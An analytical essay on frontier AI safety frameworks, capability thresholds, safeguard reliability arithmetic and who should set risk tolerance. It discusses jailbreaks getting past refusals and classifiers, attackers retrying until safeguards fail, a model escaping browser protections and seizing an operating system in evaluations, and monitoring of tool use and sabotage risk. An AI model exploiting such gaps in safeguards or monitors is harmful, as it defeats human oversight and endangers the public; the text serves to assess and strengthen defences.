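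Anthropic's earlier policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, each with specific required controls. A model that crossed a threshold needed the safeguards of the corresponding level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It still uses the levels to describe its existing protections, but it found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future capabilities.

The policy now recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make "a strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the developer has to argue that neither use of its products nor theft of the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects the argument to include evidence that people can't reliably bypass the safeguards, as well as precautions against theft.

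This is close to asking for a safety case, which safety engineers should find familiar. A developer can install every control on a list and still be unsafe if the list was wrong. To make an argument, the developer at least has to explain how the controls address the harm. But somebody must decide whether the argument is strong enough, and Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different standards. It would prefer third parties to decide, ideally as part of a system that governs all frontier developers. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its models.

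The rewrite also changed who is supposed to follow the rules. Anthropic now presents the strong arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and lists its own plans in a separate column. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

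In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding doesn't establish that the risk was high. The policy allows outside reviewers to publish their disagreement but not to stop a release.

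### Thresholds that nobody can rule out

The conditional form works best when a developer can tell whether a model has reached C. Anthropic (2026) announced on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the company's two AI research thresholds at the time, which concerned automating the work of entry-level researchers. But it added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

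Anthropic stopped waiting to establish whether a model had crossed the threshold for entry-level research work. As a sensible precaution, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed that threshold. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy took effect, and its current version has no threshold for entry-level research work. The new threshold for misaligned models covers the associated risk of sabotage, but Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable research thresholds.

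According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low in August, but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests had "saturated". A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. Although low scores can support the claim that a model is below a threshold, high scores on an easy test don't prove that the model has crossed it, so the developer has to rely on judgement.

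When OpenAI has been unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing. In February 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that these safeguards extended the approach developed for GPT-5.3-Codex.

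Even a cautious classification leaves room for argument about which safeguards it triggers. S. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. Because California requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, a disagreement about what a threshold triggers can now become a legal dispute.

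### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

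In this situation, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the August announcement.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began to monitor all of the model's use of tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, while smaller-scale training continued. The company estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

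According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, with tighter limits on access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

The threshold probably had some effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and paid for more monitoring. It is unclear how much of this was due to the threshold, because the company was also responding to the Hugging Face incident. Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on whether its new controls count as the missing Critical standard. If they do, OpenAI wrote the standard and decided that Astra met it within the same few weeks, while a valuable model was waiting for release, which is what deciding in advance was supposed to prevent.

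The designation required judgement. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and standard research tools but no ideas. Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

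These results are impressive, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the designation, so it deserves some credit for not doing so.

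### What happens to the inability argument

An inability argument requires positive evidence that the model can't do the harmful thing, so it fails if the developer can't rule the capability out, even if no one has shown that the model has it. In April 2025, OpenAI still made this argument, saying that even without safeguards its models weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. For Astra's cyber abilities, it needed to argue instead that the model resists attempts to misuse it, that monitors catch what gets through, and that only trusted users can access dangerous functions.

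It also needed a separate argument about Astra acting on its own, because a model that refuses a criminal's request could still do something harmful that nobody requested. OpenAI lists several possible claims for this argument, including that the model follows instructions reliably and that it lacks the access it would need to cause harm.

The inability argument still applies in other areas. Astra did not reach the indicative threshold for Critical on any of OpenAI's four current tests of biological design, three of which are new, and OpenAI judged it to be below High in AI self-improvement. A single model's safety can therefore depend on inability in one area and on safeguards in another.

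How hard the testers tried still matters after a developer switches to safeguards, because a safeguard's success in stopping attacks is good evidence only if the attackers were skilled and persistent.

Even when a developer has recognised a danger and chosen a safeguard, the safeguard may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers required by Anthropic's policy did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that there could be similar gaps elsewhere.

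### Harms that reach no threshold

A model can be below every capability threshold and still leave allergies out of hospital letters far too often. OpenAI's severity criterion excludes most such errors, and Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophes, such as the destabilisation of global systems. An ordinary medical error triggers no safeguards under these rules, so the hospital can't get safety requirements for it from them.

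The developers reply that they deal with such harms elsewhere. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society. Google DeepMind says its framework complements practices that address other risks. This division is arguably reasonable, because a framework that covered every possible harm could easily distract from the worst ones.

OpenAI also tested Astra for ordinary harms by checking how it responds to people at risk of self-harm, whether it protects teenagers, and whether it deletes data or makes purchases without permission. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's main tests of responses to difficult prompts.

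But "at least as good as the last model" is a weak requirement. It resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones, but that rule applies to a whole system in use. OpenAI chose difficult prompts and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use, so an integrator can't use them to estimate *p* for hospital letters. The hospital may also give a new model riskier work because it is better, and could then see more harm even if the model had improved on every test.

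The developers' reply answers the accusation that they ignore everyday harms, but integrators still have to derive the missing requirements for their own products.

### The comparison with safety integrity levels

Capability thresholds look a little like the safety integrity levels used in industrial engineering. IEC 61508, a general international standard for functional safety, defines four levels, each requiring more reliable protection than the one below. A safety function that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail on fewer than one in ten demands at level 1 and fewer than one in 10,000 at level 4.

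Engineers choose a shutdown valve's safety integrity level based on the hazard and on what else reduces the risk, so the same valve might need level 1 in one factory and level 3 in another. A model's capability level, by contrast, depends on what the model can do, so it is the same in every product.

The two kinds of level also apply to different things. A safety integrity level describes how reliable the protection must be, so its nearest equivalent in AI would be a reliability requirement on a safeguard, such as a classifier that blocks questions about weapons. The frameworks mostly lack such requirements. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework is not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

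Astra's results illustrate the complaint, because the framework has no number for deciding whether refusing 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks is enough. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each jailbreak counted as a demand on the safeguard, Astra's failure rate of 8.5% would just qualify for level 1. This comparison is loose, since OpenAI chose difficult prompts and has further layers of protection around the model.

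To protect models against theft, Google DeepMind recommends security levels based on a scale from the research organisation RAND, with higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. For a model that helps with cyberattacks, the recommended level addresses insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For a model that can automate AI research, the recommended level is two steps higher. An engineer can at least tell from these levels which attackers the protection must withstand, but not how often it may fail.

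Engineers derive a reliability target from a tolerable risk. Where their frameworks would specify that risk, Google DeepMind refers to an "acceptable level", OpenAI wants safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic does not want attackers to be "significantly more likely" to succeed.

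## Setting an acceptable risk and dividing it among safeguards

A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a responsible body has decided to accept, such as one catastrophe in 10,000 years. If it is stated as a number, engineers can use it and an estimate of the risk without safeguards to work out how often each safeguard can be allowed to fail. They can then judge whether a classifier is good enough, which they can't do from an instruction to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

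### From a tolerance to a target

Suppose that a model can help people carry out a certain kind of attack. Analysts estimate that without safeguards it would cause 10⁻² harmful events a year, or one in 100 years, and the responsible body will tolerate 10⁻⁴ a year. These figures are illustrative. The safeguards must then reduce the risk by a factor of

10⁻² / 10⁻⁴ = 100

so together they may let through at most 1% of attacks. The reasoning is the same as for a component in a car, where engineers divide the tolerable rate of an event by the rate at which it would otherwise occur.

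The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a separate classifier to read each conversation and block the dangerous ones. If each safeguard lets 10% of attacks through, and they fail independently, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases, which is the 1% allowed. Under this split, each safeguard must stop at least 90% of attacks, which a tester can check.

Other divisions give the same total. If the classifier lets through only 2%, the model may comply with half of the dangerous requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks in one of OpenAI's cyber tests. If it also let through 8.5% of real attacks, a second, independent safeguard could let through almost 12% of those. A developer would presumably choose whichever combination was cheapest.

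### Failures that safeguards share

The assumption that safeguards fail independently is a strong one. An attacker who disguises a question about a nerve agent as a question about pesticides may fool both the model and the classifier, especially if the developer trained them on similar examples. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures are shared, so that whatever defeats one also defeats the other. Each safeguard still lets through 10% of attacks. In 2% of attacks (0.2 × 0.1), both fail for the same reason. Each also fails separately in another 8%, and these failures coincide by chance in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%. The joint rate is

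0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0264

which reduces the risk by a factor of about 38 instead of 100. The model would cause 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ harmful events a year, more than two and a half times the tolerance, although each safeguard met its own target.

| Share of failures in common | Attacks that pass both safeguards | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 100-fold |
| 5% | 1.4% | 71-fold |
| 20% | 2.64% | 38-fold |
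| 50% | 5.25% | 19-fold |
| All | 10% | 10-fold |

Adding a third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. If the same 2% of attacks defeat all three, the joint rate is 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05%, which is a 49-fold reduction. More layers could not take the reduction past 50-fold, because the 2% would still get through. The developer has to make the safeguards better or make them fail for different reasons. If a fifth of failures were still shared, each of two safeguards could let through only about 4.4% of attacks to meet the target.

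Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this problem. By the 3/p rule, 30 unsuccessful attacks on each safeguard would support the two 10% figures, but would not show how often both safeguards fail together. To estimate that, testers need to attack the combined safeguards. If 300 such attacks all fail, testers have reasonable evidence that the joint failure rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 2.64%, they would expect about eight attacks to succeed.

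### Attackers who try again

These percentages also need to be defined as per attempt or per attacker, because an attacker, unlike a mechanical fault, can reword a refused request and try again. If 1% of attempts get through and attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. If every attacker makes 50 attempts, the safeguards reduce the number of successful attackers by a factor of about 2.5, not 100.

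A requirement of 1% should therefore apply to attackers with a stated amount of time and skill, rather than to prompts. Applying it to attackers also gives the developer a reason to limit attempts. If the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 5%, but only until they open another account. If anyone can download the model, nobody can count the attempts, and the attacker can remove the classifier.

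Similarly, the 300 test attempts are a fair sample only if the testers attack as real attackers would, and next year's attackers may know a trick that none of the testers thought of.

### What developers publish instead

Developers' published frameworks contain almost none of these numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100% for the highest possible standard. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results.

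The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined their best practices would have scored 54%.

Meta scored 22% for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes. Meta, for example, lists catastrophic outcomes for each area of risk, and xAI gives figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism). But none of the twelve companies combines the severity of an outcome with the probability it would accept. Without that probability, engineers can't tell whether the safeguards need to stop 90% of attacks or 99.9%.

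The scores for safeguards show the same gap. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they set measurable targets for their safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company scored above 10%. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its stated tolerance.

These scores measure what companies have published. A company might have precise internal targets, or might ignore its published commitments. The scores also depend on the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call an aspirational benchmark. The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes numerical risk estimates and helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. But readers can check the central finding, that the frameworks do not set acceptable probabilities, without accepting the scores. The study's 2026 revision still assesses Anthropic's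 policy of May 2025, not the February 2026 rewrite.

OpenAI has since gone a little further in a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The *Framework* defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. If the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", it does not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the framework's sections on accepting risk do not state an acceptable probability. OpenAI decides by comparing the model with tiers of capability, adding safety margins and making a "holistic judgment" of the evidence.

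### Estimating the risk of misuse

The calculation also needs the 10⁻², the rate of harm without safeguards. SaferAI has tried to estimate this kind of figure for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general approach, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiply four factors:

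annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, they break it into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network, gaining wider privileges there and moving to other machines. They treat every step as necessary. An expert estimates the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, and they multiply these estimates to get the probability for the whole attack.

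Their most detailed example is a ransomware gang of about ten people with about $1 million to spend. It breaks into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steals their data, encrypts their files and demands payment. Without AI, Murray and colleagues estimate that there are ten such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed. A success costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000. Rounding the damage to $0.8 million gives

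10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this baseline against a published estimate of worldwide ransom payments. If everyone in the trade earned as much as the members of these gangs, payments would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the estimate of $813 million for 2024.

The next step is to estimate how each factor changes when the attackers have an AI model. Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks: Cybench, which contains capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. They asked experts what value each factor would have if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

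This is slow work. One scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty required each expert to make 50 sets of estimates in each of two rounds. Nine of the 43 experts approached took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts.

A computer then combines the estimates. It picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. This gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. The table gives the most likely values for the ransomware scenario, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets. The columns with AI use the simulated experts' estimates.

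| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves all the test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.75 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $102 million is a product of best estimates, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is higher, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

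The width of the ranges matters most to a safeguard engineer. Suppose that a public body will tolerate $10 million a year of extra damage from this scenario. Safeguards on a model can remove only the damage that the model adds, so the engineer must first subtract the baseline. If the true total with late-2025 AI is $1.75 billion, the model adds about $1.65 billion, and the safeguards must reduce this 165-fold. If the true total is $103 million, the model adds about $1 million and needs no safeguards for this scenario. The same estimate is therefore consistent with any requirement from no safeguards to stopping more than 99% of attackers.

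Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers have full access to the model and left out the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which is the factor this calculation is meant to set. They say they could add this probability as another multiplier. At the time, they thought determined attackers could get past most safeguards, so the multiplier would have been close to 1.

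Other omissions could make the estimates too high or too low. The estimates assume that defenders do not improve, which exaggerates the damage if companies use AI to fix their own software. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find it hard to allow for rare, very costly attacks, and that the method can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. They suggest that for some decisions, the probability that damage exceeds a certain amount may be more useful than the average damage.

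### Linking test scores to attack steps

A more basic objection is that experts can't make the judgements the method requires. An expert may know a great deal about ransomware but not know how a model's ability to solve a particular puzzle would change a gang's chance of extorting money. Murray and colleagues report that many of their experts found it hard to generalise from the test tasks to ransom negotiations. They used Cybench to estimate the size of the ransom because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang can encrypt files, but they concede that neither of their two tests probably has much to do with how much victims pay.

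Some of the answers support the objection. One expert, who apparently ignored the baseline without AI, gave an estimate with AI that was three times lower. Another gave identical estimates for every level of difficulty. The experts also pointed to obstacles that no test of a model would measure. For example, an established ransomware group has to accept a gang before the two can work together, and one group, LockBit, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

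Murray and colleagues accept that no objective data connect a test score to a change in any of the factors. They reply that a trial comparing attackers with and without AI would be better, but is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, researchers cannot recruit a state's best hackers and have them attack a weapons manufacturer, half of them with a chatbot. Trials are also limited to existing models, while experts can at least make estimates for future ones. Other high-risk industries, including nuclear power, use expert judgement for similar reasons.

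This reply shows that the estimates may be the best available, but they could still be poor. The check against worldwide ransom payments applies only to the baseline. A similar check on the effect of AI would need records of real attacks in which investigators knew what help the attackers had received.

Experts could also estimate directly how much damage a given model would do, without multiplying separate factors. They could then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out, such as more gangs joining when attacks pay well, or companies spending more on defence as losses rise. But two experts might give similar totals for opposite reasons without anyone noticing. With separate factors, a critic can argue that an estimate of 200 attempts a year is too high and recalculate the total. It would make sense to use both methods and investigate when the answers differ.

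### Words or numbers

Goemans and colleagues state the risk limit in their cyber template in words. They argue that this is more honest than using a number, which would imply a rigour that nobody can yet achieve, but they admit that words leave a lot of room for interpretation.

The ransomware estimates largely support them. When the ends of a range differ by a factor of about 200, a developer that wants to release its model can find a defensible figure below almost any limit. A number might then do more harm than a vague phrase, because people would trust it more.

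A developer who writes "no unacceptable risk" instead of a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. Somebody still decides that the safeguards are good enough, and outsiders find that decision harder to challenge. The history of nuclear power suggests that poor numbers can be useful. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first thorough estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the Commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. Yet the study had found that much of the danger came from minor faults rather than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year began with such faults.

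In the safeguard calculation, the proportion of attacks that get through is much easier to measure than the rate of harm without safeguards, which may be uncertain by a factor of 100 or more. A developer can measure the proportion by paying skilled people to attack its model and counting their successes. A company could therefore publish a target such as "no more than one in 100 skilled attackers succeeds within a week" without claiming to know how many catastrophes this would prevent. Outsiders could then check whether the company had met its target, although it would still be unclear whether one in 100 is low enough.

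### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has another rule for deciding when to stop adding safeguards. Whoever is responsible for a risk must make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Meeting a numerical limit is not enough if a cheap measure would reduce the risk further. Feakins and colleagues recommend this principle for frontier AI.

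In the example with two safeguards that share a fifth of their failures, 2.64 × 10⁻⁴ harmful events a year remain. If each event does $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $264,000 a year. The developer considers two improvements, each costing $200,000 a year. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the expected loss by about $59,000 a year, while rebuilding the classifier so that it fails independently of the model would lower the loss by $164,000.

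The rebuilt classifier costs about 1.2 times its benefit, which is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the developer should pay for it. The third safeguard costs 3.4 times its benefit. Whether that is grossly disproportionate is arguable, because the law sets no threshold ratio. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject both improvements, but ALARP is deliberately stricter and puts the burden on the developer to justify making no further improvements.

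ALARP still needs an estimate of the risk. If the rate of harm without safeguards were 100 times lower, the rebuilt classifier would save only $1,640 a year, and the developer could reasonably refuse to pay for it.

ALARP is also hard to apply to the worst harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity, and therefore the risk, would seem to be infinite. No finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the probability of an infinite harm, so a developer applying ALARP could never stop reducing it. Feakins and colleagues suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because a developer may still release a system once further reductions would cost too much. That works only if somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe or sets a probability below which everyone agrees to ignore it, and either choice is a decision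 about risk tolerance.

### What the EU and California require

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer than the companies' own frameworks to requiring a risk tolerance. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Those that sign it must write down criteria for accepting each systemic risk, compare their models with those criteria, and release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable.

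CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria are risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must set the tiers in advance so that they can't relax them just before a release.

A capability tier is a real constraint but, like the thresholds in the companies' own frameworks, it doesn't specify what proportion of attackers the safeguards must stop. In *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. That sets a minimum standard of effort, which a company could meet and still exceed its risk tolerance. This would happen if the best available classifier let through 10% of attacks and the tolerance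 allowed only 1%.

California's SB 53 requires even less on this point. Section 22757.12 of the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk and applies safeguards, but the developer chooses the thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, and contrasts the bill with a much broader one that the Governor vetoed in 2024. In *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature acknowledges that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

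Breaking a published framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, according to Stelling and colleagues, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, because it is much easier to show that a company missed a target of stopping 99% of skilled attackers than that it failed to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Regulators who want measurable targets probably have to require them from every developer.

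### Who sets the tolerance

Developers currently decide how much risk from their models is acceptable. This has practical advantages, because they know the most about their models and can act fastest when something changes. But they also earn money from releasing them, and most of the people who would be harmed by an engineered virus or a power cut have no say in the decision. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

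Feakins and colleagues describe two roles that the developers' frameworks tend to merge. Regulators, users, developers and others affected by the risk should decide how much remaining risk to tolerate. A named "risk owner" then decides whether a particular risk is acceptable or needs more work, and must document the reasons. A company's chief executive could reasonably be the risk owner, but it is harder to justify letting the same person decide how much risk to tolerate.

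Weighing a model's risk against its benefits, which Goemans and colleagues leave to others, involves values as well as engineering. A society might accept more risk from a model that speeds up the development of medicines than from one that mainly writes advertisements. A safety engineer has no special authority to make that trade-off, and neither does a company, particularly when the people who would benefit are not the ones who would bear the risk.

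Another reason for a public body to set the limit is that the companies' risks add up. If each of the twelve companies with frameworks adopted a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ catastrophes a year and just met it, the total would be 1.2 × 10⁻³ a year, or about one catastrophe every 830 years. Each company could defend its own figure, but none would have decided to accept the total. Only a body with authority over all the companies can set a total, divide it among them, and change the shares when another company enters.

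Nuclear regulation provides a partial model. The US regulator uses a benchmark of less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation, and reactor operators produce detailed risk estimates to compare with it. AI regulators could set a tolerance in the same way, but the estimates would be much weaker, and most of the evidence would come from the AI companies. Regulators would at least need the right to run their own attacks on the safeguards, with all the layers active and for as long as a determined attacker would try.
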